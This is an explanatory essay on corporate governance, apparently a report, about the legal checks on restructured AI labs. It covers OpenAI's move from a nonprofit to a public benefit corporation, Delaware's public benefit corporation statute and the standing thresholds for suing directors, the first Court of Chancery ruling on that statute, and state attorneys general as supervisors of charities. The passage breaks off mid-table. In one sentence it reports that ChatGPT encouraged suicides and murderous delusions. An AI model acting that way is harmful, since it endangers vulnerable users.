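# Who can constrain a restructured AI company: attorneys general, courts, regulators, investors and safety advocates

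## How an AI company's mission and its commercial structure came into conflict

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each says it works for the benefit of humanity, but each also depends on investors who expect a return, a vote or a contractual right to use the technology. Most of the time a company can satisfy both aims, since a useful product that sells well is good for users and shareholders. They conflict when the choice that best serves the public would cost investors a lot of money. Management then has to choose, and it matters whether anyone outside management can stop, change or penalise the decision.

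A check is a person or body with the power to constrain an AI company. State attorneys general, courts, regulators, large investors, trustees and employees are all arguably checks. Their powers became a pressing practical concern when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, because both companies now owe far more to outside investors than they did when they wrote their missions.

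### Nonprofits, ordinary corporations and the form in between

Shareholders of an ordinary corporation elect directors, who run the business for the shareholders' financial benefit. The directors can spend money on safety or turn down a profitable deal, but they need to be able to defend the choice as good for the company in the long run.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may charge for its work and pay salaries, but it may not pass its surplus to insiders or backers.

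A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, but its directors have an extra duty. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) summarises section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law as requiring them to balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit.

An organisation's legal mission is the purpose written into its founding documents, which creates obligations that a statement on its website does not. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes a certificate of incorporation that gives the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. The certificate also bars the organisation from existing for anyone's private gain, dedicates its property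 "irrevocably" to the charitable purpose, and requires any assets left if it dissolves to go to another charity or to a government.

OpenAI's wording of its mission has shifted. The later version is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign that a former OpenAI employee helped to organise, stresses that building AGI is not itself the mission. But in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), the mission is "to build" AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI used both versions within a few pages. The wording matters because raising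 more money and moving faster will nearly always look faithful to a mission to build AGI, whereas slowing down can also be faithful to a mission to make sure that AGI turns out well, whoever builds it.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2026

| Date | Structure | Who controls the business | What investors can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2015 | A nonprofit alone | The nonprofit's board | Nothing: there is no stock |
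| March 2019 | A capped-profit company under the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Up to a cap, 100 times the investment for the first investors |
| 27 December 2024 (plan) | A PBC alongside the nonprofit | No longer the nonprofit | No cap |
| 5 May 2025 (revised plan) | A PBC under the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | No cap |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI Group PBC under the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit | The Foundation, which appoints every director | No cap |

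In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the US tax authority that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities and did not intend to play any role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The cost of computing power changed those plans. OpenAI says its board changed its mind in 2018, and illustrates the growing need for computing power with GPT-3, released in 2020, which took over 17,000 times as much as GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI wrote that account to defend a later restructuring, so it is not neutral, but it is hard to see how donations could have kept up with growth on that scale.

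In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also told investors in writing that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. On paper, these rules settled any conflict in the mission's favour. Their effectiveness came into doubt in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to reinstate him.

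By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to issue ordinary shares. OpenAI (2024) presented its 27 December plan as a way to get "a stronger non-profit supported by the for-profit's success". Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, described a more conventional money-making corporation alongside a nonprofit arm. The nonprofit would have had money but would no longer have controlled the company. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI now described the nonprofit's work as charitable initiatives in fields such as health care, education and science, a very different role from overseeing the development of AGI.

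Whether OpenAI needed the change is disputed. The company told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its existing structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on near-term changes. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, published by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the restructuring, quotes University of Chicago finance professor Luigi Zingales, who replied that a cap on returns of 100 times the investment does not really constrain fundraising. That reply seems hasty, because OpenAI negotiated caps investor by investor and the 100-fold figure applied only to the first round. Obsolete argues more convincingly that a cap matters only if the company does extraordinarily well, so investors who fight to remove it must think such success is a real possibility. In that case, the nonprofit was giving up something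 valuable.

On 5 May 2025 the board decided to leave the nonprofit in control, reversing half of the restructuring plan. OpenAI (2025) credited civic leaders and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California for the decision. The company still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but made less sense with many efforts competing. Fortune (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, would not say how large a stake the nonprofit would get.

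The answer came on 28 October 2025, when Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the recapitalization was complete. (The term covers the conversion of the for-profit arm into a PBC and the new division of its shares.) Both attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it, on conditions. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split at closing:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group PBC | Approximate value |
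|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The last value is calculated from the other two, which imply a company worth about $500 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Class N's special voting rights let the Foundation appoint all of the PBC's directors and replace them at any time.

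Whether the charity came out ahead depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with some $167 billion in shares and rights to shares. That is much better than a claim on distant profits that might never arrive. But if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, most of the money will go to other shareholders, whereas the old caps would have sent most of it to the nonprofit.

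The percentages have since changed, because selling new shares reduces each existing holder's percentage of the company, even though the value of their stake may rise. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. It put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion, or a little more than a fifth of the company after the investment. By November, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the company was valued at $1.25 trillion and planned to list on the stock market in 2027.

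### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two labs have the same ambition but quite different legal structures. Anthropic is a PBC, and its certificate of incorporation gives its public benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. DeepMind's promise to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" comes from its "About" page and is not a legal purpose, so Alphabet's shareholders could not hold a director to it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares all three companies and concludes that these differences matter little, because each company ends up resolving any tension with its mission in favour of financial interest. Anthropic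 is certainly under financial pressure. It lost $1.26 billion on its operations in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion, and has to keep paying for computing. But the paper's conclusion is a strong one, and a single decision shows why it is difficult to prove or refute from outside.

### Holding back a profitable model

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that is clearly better than its rivals'. A week before release, the company's testers find signs that it could help unskilled people break into hospital networks. They aren't sure, but three more months of work would probably settle it.

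The cost of waiting can be roughly estimated. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's net revenue was running at $50 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If the new model would raise that by a fifth (an invented figure), a three-month delay would lose about $2.5 billion in sales. Those sales may be the smaller part of the cost, because some customers will go to a competitor and stay there. OpenAI has also committed to spending more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, which would be harder to pay for if a delay unsettled its planned listing. When Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in early 2026, $35 billion of it was contingent on a listing or a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

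The losers from a delay are easy to identify and include Microsoft, Amazon, employees who own stock, and the OpenAI Foundation itself, whose grants for disease research depend on the same share price. A delay would benefit rival labs and the hospitals and patients that an attack would have hit, but those hospitals and patients would never know it had helped them. If OpenAI releases the model on schedule, they will not know about the doubts either, because only the testers, their managers and any directors the managers tell will know.

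If the testers' doubt reaches the directors, the company's legal form affects what they are supposed to do with it. Alphabet's directors could justify waiting by pointing to the risk of lawsuits and damage to the brand. The directors of a typical PBC would weigh the hospitals' interests against the shareholders'. Under the agreement that California Attorney General (2025) published, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That rule is demanding, but someone still has to decide that the testers' worry is a safety question rather than an ordinary bug to fix after launch.

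Releasing the model would not prove bad faith either. OpenAI claims in its published charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. A director could sincerely believe that a three-month delay would let a less careful company take the lead and leave the public worse off. The same argument is also convenient for anyone who holds shares, so an outsider who sees only the release date cannot tell whether concern for the public or financial interest decided the matter.

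### Five questions to ask of any check

The hospital case gives a fair test of whether a check could make a difference.

1. Does it have standing, the legal right to bring this particular claim before a court? Plenty of people may object to a release without having any right to sue over it. For a check that works outside the courts, the equivalent is a vote, a seat on a committee or a term in a contract.
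2. Does it have information? Here that means learning of the testers' doubt, and in enough detail to judge it, before the release and not from a news story afterwards.
3. What remedy can it get? A remedy is whatever a successful check obtains, such as an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), a penalty, a change of directors or the undoing of a transaction. A fine imposed a year later may make the company more careful next time, but it does nothing for the hospitals this time.
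4. How fast can it act? The testers' doubt leaves a week. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office had investigated OpenAI's restructuring plans for a year and a half. That pace can suit a change of corporate structure, which the parties can postpone while they negotiate. It is far too slow for a product launch.
5. Do the people who hold the power want the outcome that the mission describes? Microsoft was able to block OpenAI's restructuring, and it gave its consent in exchange for new partnership terms and its $135 billion stake. It had every right to bargain for its own shareholders, but nobody should count on a commercial partner to use a veto on the public's behalf.

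## What a public benefit corporation's directors must do, and who can sue them

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware PBCs. If the testers' doubt about the hospital model reached either company's board, Delaware law would determine what the directors had to weigh and who could sue them over their decision. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter is short, with eight sections (361 to 368), some of which cover only formalities such as the wording on stock certificates.

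### The duty to balance

Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The definition is broad and covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as such. Artistic, medical, religious and technological effects qualify. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects.

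A PBC's directors must consider the interests of people other than shareholders for their own sake. Under ordinary corporate law, directors may consider those interests only as a means of increasing long-term value for shareholders, as Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*.

But the statute has no ranking of the three interests and no minimum weight for any of them. In the hospital case, a board could record that hospitals faced a harm of uncertain size, that waiting would cost about $2.5 billion in sales, and that a less careful rival might pull ahead. It could then vote for either release or delay, and both votes would count as balancing. (OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule on safety and security questions, where their agreement with California limits them to the mission.)

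A broad mission gives directors even more discretion. The law firm Cooley (2026) advises PBCs to define their public benefit precisely, since directors can only balance interests they have identified. Anthropic's certificate refers to the long-term benefit of humanity, and a director could probably defend almost any product decision in those terms.

### How the law protects directors

Under section 365(b), the PBC rules give directors no duty to anyone whose only connection with the company is an interest in its public benefit or exposure to its conduct, even if the mission is supposed to help that person. A hospital that lost its records in an attack might have a claim under some other law, but it could not sue the directors for failing to balance the interests the PBC rules require them to consider. Only stockholders may bring that suit, as Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022)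 notes.

Under a safe harbor in the same subsection, the law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, reads the last condition as a ban on corporate waste, which is a transaction so one-sided that no reasonable person would agree to it. Neither releasing the hospital model nor holding it back for three months is close to waste.

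"Disinterested" also has a narrower meaning than a layperson might expect. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. A director with $50 million of company stock can therefore still count as disinterested, despite having an obvious personal reason to want the model released on time.

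Section 365(c) also limits directors' liability for damages. Delaware lets corporations excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. If a PBC's directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate says otherwise. Before Delaware's legislature made this the default in 2020, a company had to write the protection into its certificate.

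According to Practical Law (2020), a shareholder could still allege that the board abandoned one of the three aims, or that it pursued all three but made a trade-off no rational person would make. Without a conflict of interest, the shareholder would have to seek an injunction instead of damages. An injunction is more useful to the hospitals anyway, but only if a shareholder learns of the problem and gets to court before the release.

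### What shareholders can find out

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore sets the standards and judges the company against them. A company's certificate or bylaws can require it to publish the statement, issue it more often or get an outside certification, but the law doesn't.

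A statement sent to all the shareholders of a large listed company will presumably become public anyway. It could show that the company had no serious procedure for delaying a release, but it is very unlikely to show that testers raised a doubt about one model in a particular week.

Section 220 of Delaware's general corporation law also lets a holder of even one share inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 narrowed this right in March 2025. The shareholder must now describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The bill also limited "books and records" to a list of mostly formal documents, including the certificate of incorporation and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received in connection with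 board action, annual financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence.

To get anything beyond the list, such as emails, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential. (If a company has not kept minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.) A shareholder could therefore get a memo about the hospital model that went to the board, but mostly could not get messages between the testers and their manager. Those messages are the records that would matter if the manager had decided not to tell the board.

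A Section 220 request would also be too slow. The company has five business days to answer before the shareholder can ask a court to enforce the request, and only a week remains after the testers raise their doubt. Section 220 can help a shareholder prepare a lawsuit about a past decision, but not discover a decision the company is about to make.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Section 367 sets a minimum holding for anyone who sues to enforce the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less. Two percent of a company worth more than $100 million exceeds $2 million, so the $2 million threshold would apply to any listed frontier lab.

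| Company | Smallest holding that qualifies | Value of that holding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its offer price of $83 a share | 24,097 shares | $2 million |
| Anthropic at $120 a share (invented price) | 16,667 shares | $2 million |
| OpenAI, unlisted and worth $852 billion, as in May 2026 | 2% of the shares | about $17 billion |
| OpenAI, unlisted and worth $1.25 trillion, as in November 2026 | 2% of the shares | $25 billion |
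| OpenAI, if it listed at $1.25 trillion | 0.00016% of the shares | $2 million |

The plaintiffs' shares are valued at the market price on the day they file, so the offer price is only a guide for Anthropic. Plaintiffs may pool their shares. A pension fund could easily meet the Anthropic threshold, and so could a few dozen early employees or a moderately rich campaign group. The plaintiffs keep their $2 million of stock and can sell it later, though they risk a fall in its price.

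At OpenAI, the 2% threshold excludes nearly everyone. Even the $15 billion that Amazon agreed in early 2026 to invest without conditions would not have bought 2% at a valuation of $852 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft own enough, but the Foundation can replace the directors without suing them, and Microsoft has its own commercial reasons to want new models. If OpenAI does list in 2027, the stake needed to bring a balancing suit will drop from tens of billions of dollars to $2 million on the first day of trading. Listing may increase outside shareholders' power over the company's mission more than any other single change, though most critics regard it as a threat to that mission.

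Shareholders who meet the section 367 threshold must still satisfy the other conditions for a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. For example, section 327 generally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision, so a campaign group that bought $2 million of shares after reading about the hospital attacks would be too late. The 2020 amendments also closed a possible way around the threshold by extending section 367 from derivative suits to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing duty.

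### The first court ruling

No public count of balancing suits seems to exist, and some shareholders may have filed claims that settled quietly. Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law on the form until 29 July 2026. That day, the court ruled against the shareholders in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, though theirs was not really a balancing suit because they were complaining about money.

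The company in the case, MPower Financing, lends to international students. In early 2025 it was running out of cash, and its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of January. Two funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock and $109 million of its debt offered to rescue it in return for the right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in the last funding round, in 2021. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for alternatives and accepted the offer.

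Other shareholders sued, mainly arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. They relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision that requires directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this duty does not bind a PBC's directors, because focusing only on price is inconsistent with their duty to balance different interests. He dismissed the case under the safe harbor, but left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions.

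The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members had no conflict of interest, so they had to show that the directors were uninformed. Cook held that they needed to plead facts about all three interests in section 365(a), but they had covered only the shareholders' financial interests. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that advises PBCs, the complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what type of company MPower was.

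Morrison Foerster suggests that if this reasoning requires a plaintiff to show that directors were uninformed about all three interests, a director might have a defence after considering just one. An AI lab's board that had studied its revenue forecasts carefully but never asked about hospitals could then still claim to be informed. That would be a strange reading of a duty to balance, and the court did not have to go that far, since these plaintiffs had ignored the mission altogether. Cooley notes that MPower won because of what the complaint left out, without anyone having to prove that the committee had thought about the students.

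So after thirteen years, Delaware courts have issued no written ruling on a claim that directors neglected a PBC's mission. A well-prepared plaintiff would start by requesting board records and looking for minutes in which the public benefit never came up. Cook noted twice that these shareholders had not requested records. Cooley and Morrison Foerster now advise directors to avoid such gaps in the minutes by documenting how they considered all three interests. That advice might improve board discussions, or it might only add a standard paragraph to the minutes.

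### Leaving PBC status

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation if its board proposes an amendment to its certificate and its shareholders approve it. Until 2020, the amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares, so holders of just over a third could block it. In some conversions, shareholders also had appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair value for their shares and be paid that amount in cash. According to Cooley, the 2020 amendments to the PBC statute eliminated both the two-thirds requirement and the appraisal rights to make the PBC form easier to adopt.

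The general rule for amendments now applies, so the change needs a majority of the outstanding voting shares unless the company's certificate requires more. The balancing duty still binds directors when they propose to abolish it, but the safe harbor also covers that decision. The people the mission was meant to benefit have no vote. Where one holder has most of the votes, as Anthropic's founders do in its general shareholder vote, the other shareholders could not vote the change down.

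Elon Musk's AI company xAI has already abandoned Nevada's equivalent of public benefit corporation status. Musk incorporated it there in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada's reporting rules were tougher than Delaware's. The Decoder reported that xAI would need an outsider to assess its compliance every year and would have to publish a report on its public impact.

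In May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC investigation, reports that the change came to light the following year through filings with Nevada's secretary of state. The episode shows that a frontier lab's public-benefit obligations can last less than two years, and that stricter reporting rules are little help if the company can opt out of them. It doesn't show how hard it would be to win a vote to drop the status in Delaware, where the law is different and a listed company could hardly hold such a vote in secret.

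### Permission without compulsion

Lawfare published the basic case against relying on the benefit corporation form, which is that its statement of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure will do little to stop a company that uses the public as a pretext while pursuing profit. Delaware's statute supports this. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), wrote that PBC directors "can and must balance". The law strongly protects their freedom to balance, but enforcing their duty to do so depends on a shareholder who owns enough stock, has evidence from inside the boardroom and cares enough about the mission to sue.

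Defenders of the form reply that permission is valuable when shareholders object. Its value depends on the decision. It adds fairly little for a three-month delay, because an ordinary corporation's directors could justify the same delay, and courts rarely second-guess that kind of judgment.

The permission matters much more when someone wants to buy the company. Suppose one bidder offers $900 billion for a lab and plans to disband its safety team, while another offers $800 billion and would keep the team. Directors selling control of an ordinary corporation would struggle to justify the lower bid, since *Revlon* requires them to seek the best price. After *Drakes Landing*, a PBC's directors could accept the lower bid or refuse to sell at all. Morrison Foerster notes that some lawyers call this feature a "sweet pill", a milder version of the poison pills that companies use against hostile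 takeovers.

Permission to balance profit against other interests is useful only to directors who want to use it and who keep their seats afterwards. Shareholders who can't win in court can still vote for a different board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's structure, evidently saw this problem. Their paper, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes the PBC form as the company's first step and the trust that elects directors as its main innovation. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's board has a similar purpose. In both companies, who picks the directors matters more than the balancing duty.

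### Does legal structure change what the companies do?

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, tried to answer this in a study that the AI Now Institute published in November 2026. Lévesque examines each company's legal structure alongside its conduct, which allows comparisons among the three labs and between OpenAI now and under its earlier structures.

*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a notice that preceded the study, states that structure alone does not force companies to live up to their missions, that these structures cannot withstand financial pressure, and that stock-market listings will also weaken the incentives. The study goes further and concludes that financial interest wins every time.

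The cautious version is well supported, at least for the PBC form. The statute leaves directors to weigh the mission against other interests, no court has yet enforced it to protect a mission, and xAI, which is not one of the three companies in the comparison, dropped its PBC status when it chose to. OpenAI's removal of its profit caps is further evidence, since investors wanted the caps gone and the structure did not prevent it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of legal developments, connects OpenAI's history to what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal limits.

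The bold version is much harder to establish. Three companies make a small sample, and besides having similar missions, they compete for the same customers and researchers and need enormous amounts of computing power. Financial pressure helped cause OpenAI's changes of structure, which coincided with huge growth in its products and costs, so comparing its conduct before and after can't isolate the effect of the law.

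Outsiders can see a profitable release but may never learn that directors held back a model, so a study of visible conduct will also tend to underestimate the directors' restraint.

Some evidence also suggests that stronger structures have effects, though not always the intended ones. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. By Fortune's count, only three for-profit businesses have ever done so. One of the arrangements ended in "spectacular failure" and another has already broken down once. The paper's title refers to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. Such conflicts would be less likely if the guardians had no real power.

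OpenAI's board used that kind of power when it dismissed Altman, though Microsoft and most of the staff soon forced it to reverse the decision. Lévesque's sceptical conclusion fits the outcome but not the dismissal itself, because a board answering to investors would have been far less likely to attempt it.

The study could not test the prediction that listings will make matters worse, because it appeared in the same month that Anthropic went public. Lévesque also expects listings to give advocates new openings through shareholder activism and securities law. Anyone who has held $2 million of Anthropic stock since the offering can now bring the kind of balancing suit that Delaware's courts have yet to decide.

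## State attorneys general as supervisors of charities

A charity has no shareholders to bring even the limited kind of suit that Delaware allows against a PBC's directors. If a charity's directors sold its property cheaply to a friend, the people it exists to help would lose, but they are usually too numerous and loosely defined for a court to let one of them sue on behalf of the rest. American states give that job to the attorney general, who can investigate the directors, sue them for breaching their duties, and ask a judge to block a transaction, recover property or remove the directors.

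### Why two states could supervise OpenAI

Delaware had a claim to supervise OpenAI's nonprofit because it incorporated there in 2015. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

California claims authority over OpenAI because the company operates and holds assets there. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that ended the state's review, cites a statute that gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The statute also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, so moving its head office to Texas would not alone have freed OpenAI from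 the attorney general's supervision.

A private person can ask California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied for that status, and the office refused in April 2025.

OpenAI and the two states disagreed about what the attorneys general should protect. A charitable trust consists of assets that someone holds for a public purpose and may not divert to private gain. OpenAI told California in May 2025 that even if such a trust existed, the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit arm. On that view, the attorney general's main task is to ensure that the nonprofit gets a fair price for those interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that lawyers for the states argued that the public mission itself had to survive the restructuring.

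### Blue Cross and Hershey

A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told the Inquirer that states rarely intervene in a nonprofit's basic structure, and that when they do, it is usually over the business activities of nonprofit hospitals.

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Consumer groups and state officials argued that the business had been built as a charity and that its value belonged to the public. Blue Cross eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. California's Department of Corporations, which then licensed health plans, did much of the negotiating, so the case is a better precedent for the public's claim to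 a charity's value than for the attorney general's power to enforce that claim.

Campaigners wanted the same outcome for OpenAI as in the health cases, with the money going to a charity that OpenAI's directors did not run. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit was not converting, and that the health cases relied on a statute about health facilities. The statute is a real difference, but the first argument is less convincing because Blue Cross also began by keeping control of a for-profit subsidiary.

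In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling control of Hershey Foods. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, had left his fortune to the trust for a boarding school for poor children, and by 2002 it held about 77% of the company's votes. That July, news broke that the trustees were looking for a buyer, partly because so much of the school's wealth was in one company's stock. Workers and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, won a preliminary injunction against the sale on 4 September. Two weeks later, the trustees rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley and gave up on selling.

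Fisher blocked the Hershey sale in about six weeks, which shows how quickly an attorney general can act once a plan is public. But the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from Hershey's share price that blocking the sale cost the trust roughly $850 million. Fisher may have had a political reason to put the town's workers, who were voters, ahead of the school's pupils, who were the trust's beneficiaries.

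### The review of OpenAI, October 2024 to October 2025

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. On 6 December, a deputy to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI quoting the clause that irrevocably dedicates its assets to charity. The deputy asked for the restructuring plan, the value of the assets and an explanation of how OpenAI would transfer them, all by 8 January. Bonta's office would not tell The Markup whether it received an answer.

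Delaware hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis to support the state official who led the talks. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported on 29 May that Jennings was still planning to hire a bank for an independent valuation. OpenAI had announced more than three weeks earlier that its nonprofit would stay in control, so the states won their largest concession before Delaware had its own estimate of the nonprofit's value.

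OpenAI defended itself on 15 May in a letter answering a petition from nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders. It compared itself to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whose nonprofit foundation controls a company that does business with Google and others. It also said that the nonprofit received a stake equal to the fair market value of the assets it moved into the for-profit arm in 2019, based on an independent valuation.

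The letter is strong on control, because OpenAI had changed its plan ten days earlier, but weak on price. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit will exchange its economic interests for a "substantial equity stake" but gave no figure. It also declined to discuss the extent of the office's authority, or whether California or Delaware law applied, because it was cooperating with both states. It could therefore still contest California's authority if the cooperation ended.

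In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. According to Obsolete, they said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this requirement. This was an ambitious use of charity law because it treated a product's safety as part of a nonprofit's duty to its beneficiaries.

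That month, The Decoder relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move. Sam Altman later wrote that he had told Bonta in October that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Obsolete described his account as inconsistent with what executives had told the Journal, though OpenAI may have dropped the idea by then.

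The prospect of losing OpenAI seems to have mattered to the state. The agreement's opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for California's economy. This is odd in a document about a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority for safety.

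OpenAI was under pressure too. According to PYMNTS, investors had made about $19 billion conditional on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of 2025. If it missed the deadline, some of that money would turn into debt and some might be lost. A lawsuit could therefore have seriously damaged OpenAI even if the company eventually won, so much of the states' bargaining power came from their ability to delay the restructuring.

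OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. California signed its agreement on 27 October, and Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day. No judge heard evidence on whether the restructuring served the mission or whether the price was fair. Under its terms, the California agreement does not settle anyone's rights in other litigation.

Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The review took a year, so "hastily" is unfair. But legal experts repeatedly told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to show that the restructuring would advance its mission, and the settlement spared it from having to prove this in public at a trial.

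### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

The old nonprofit had a claim to the profits above the caps and a small ordinary stake, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%. It exchanged both, along with most of its role in managing the business, for the 26% stake and the warrant. It kept control of the board and the power to approve safety decisions.

The offer improved considerably during 2025:

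| Date | Value of the nonprofit's stake | Valuation of OpenAI | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
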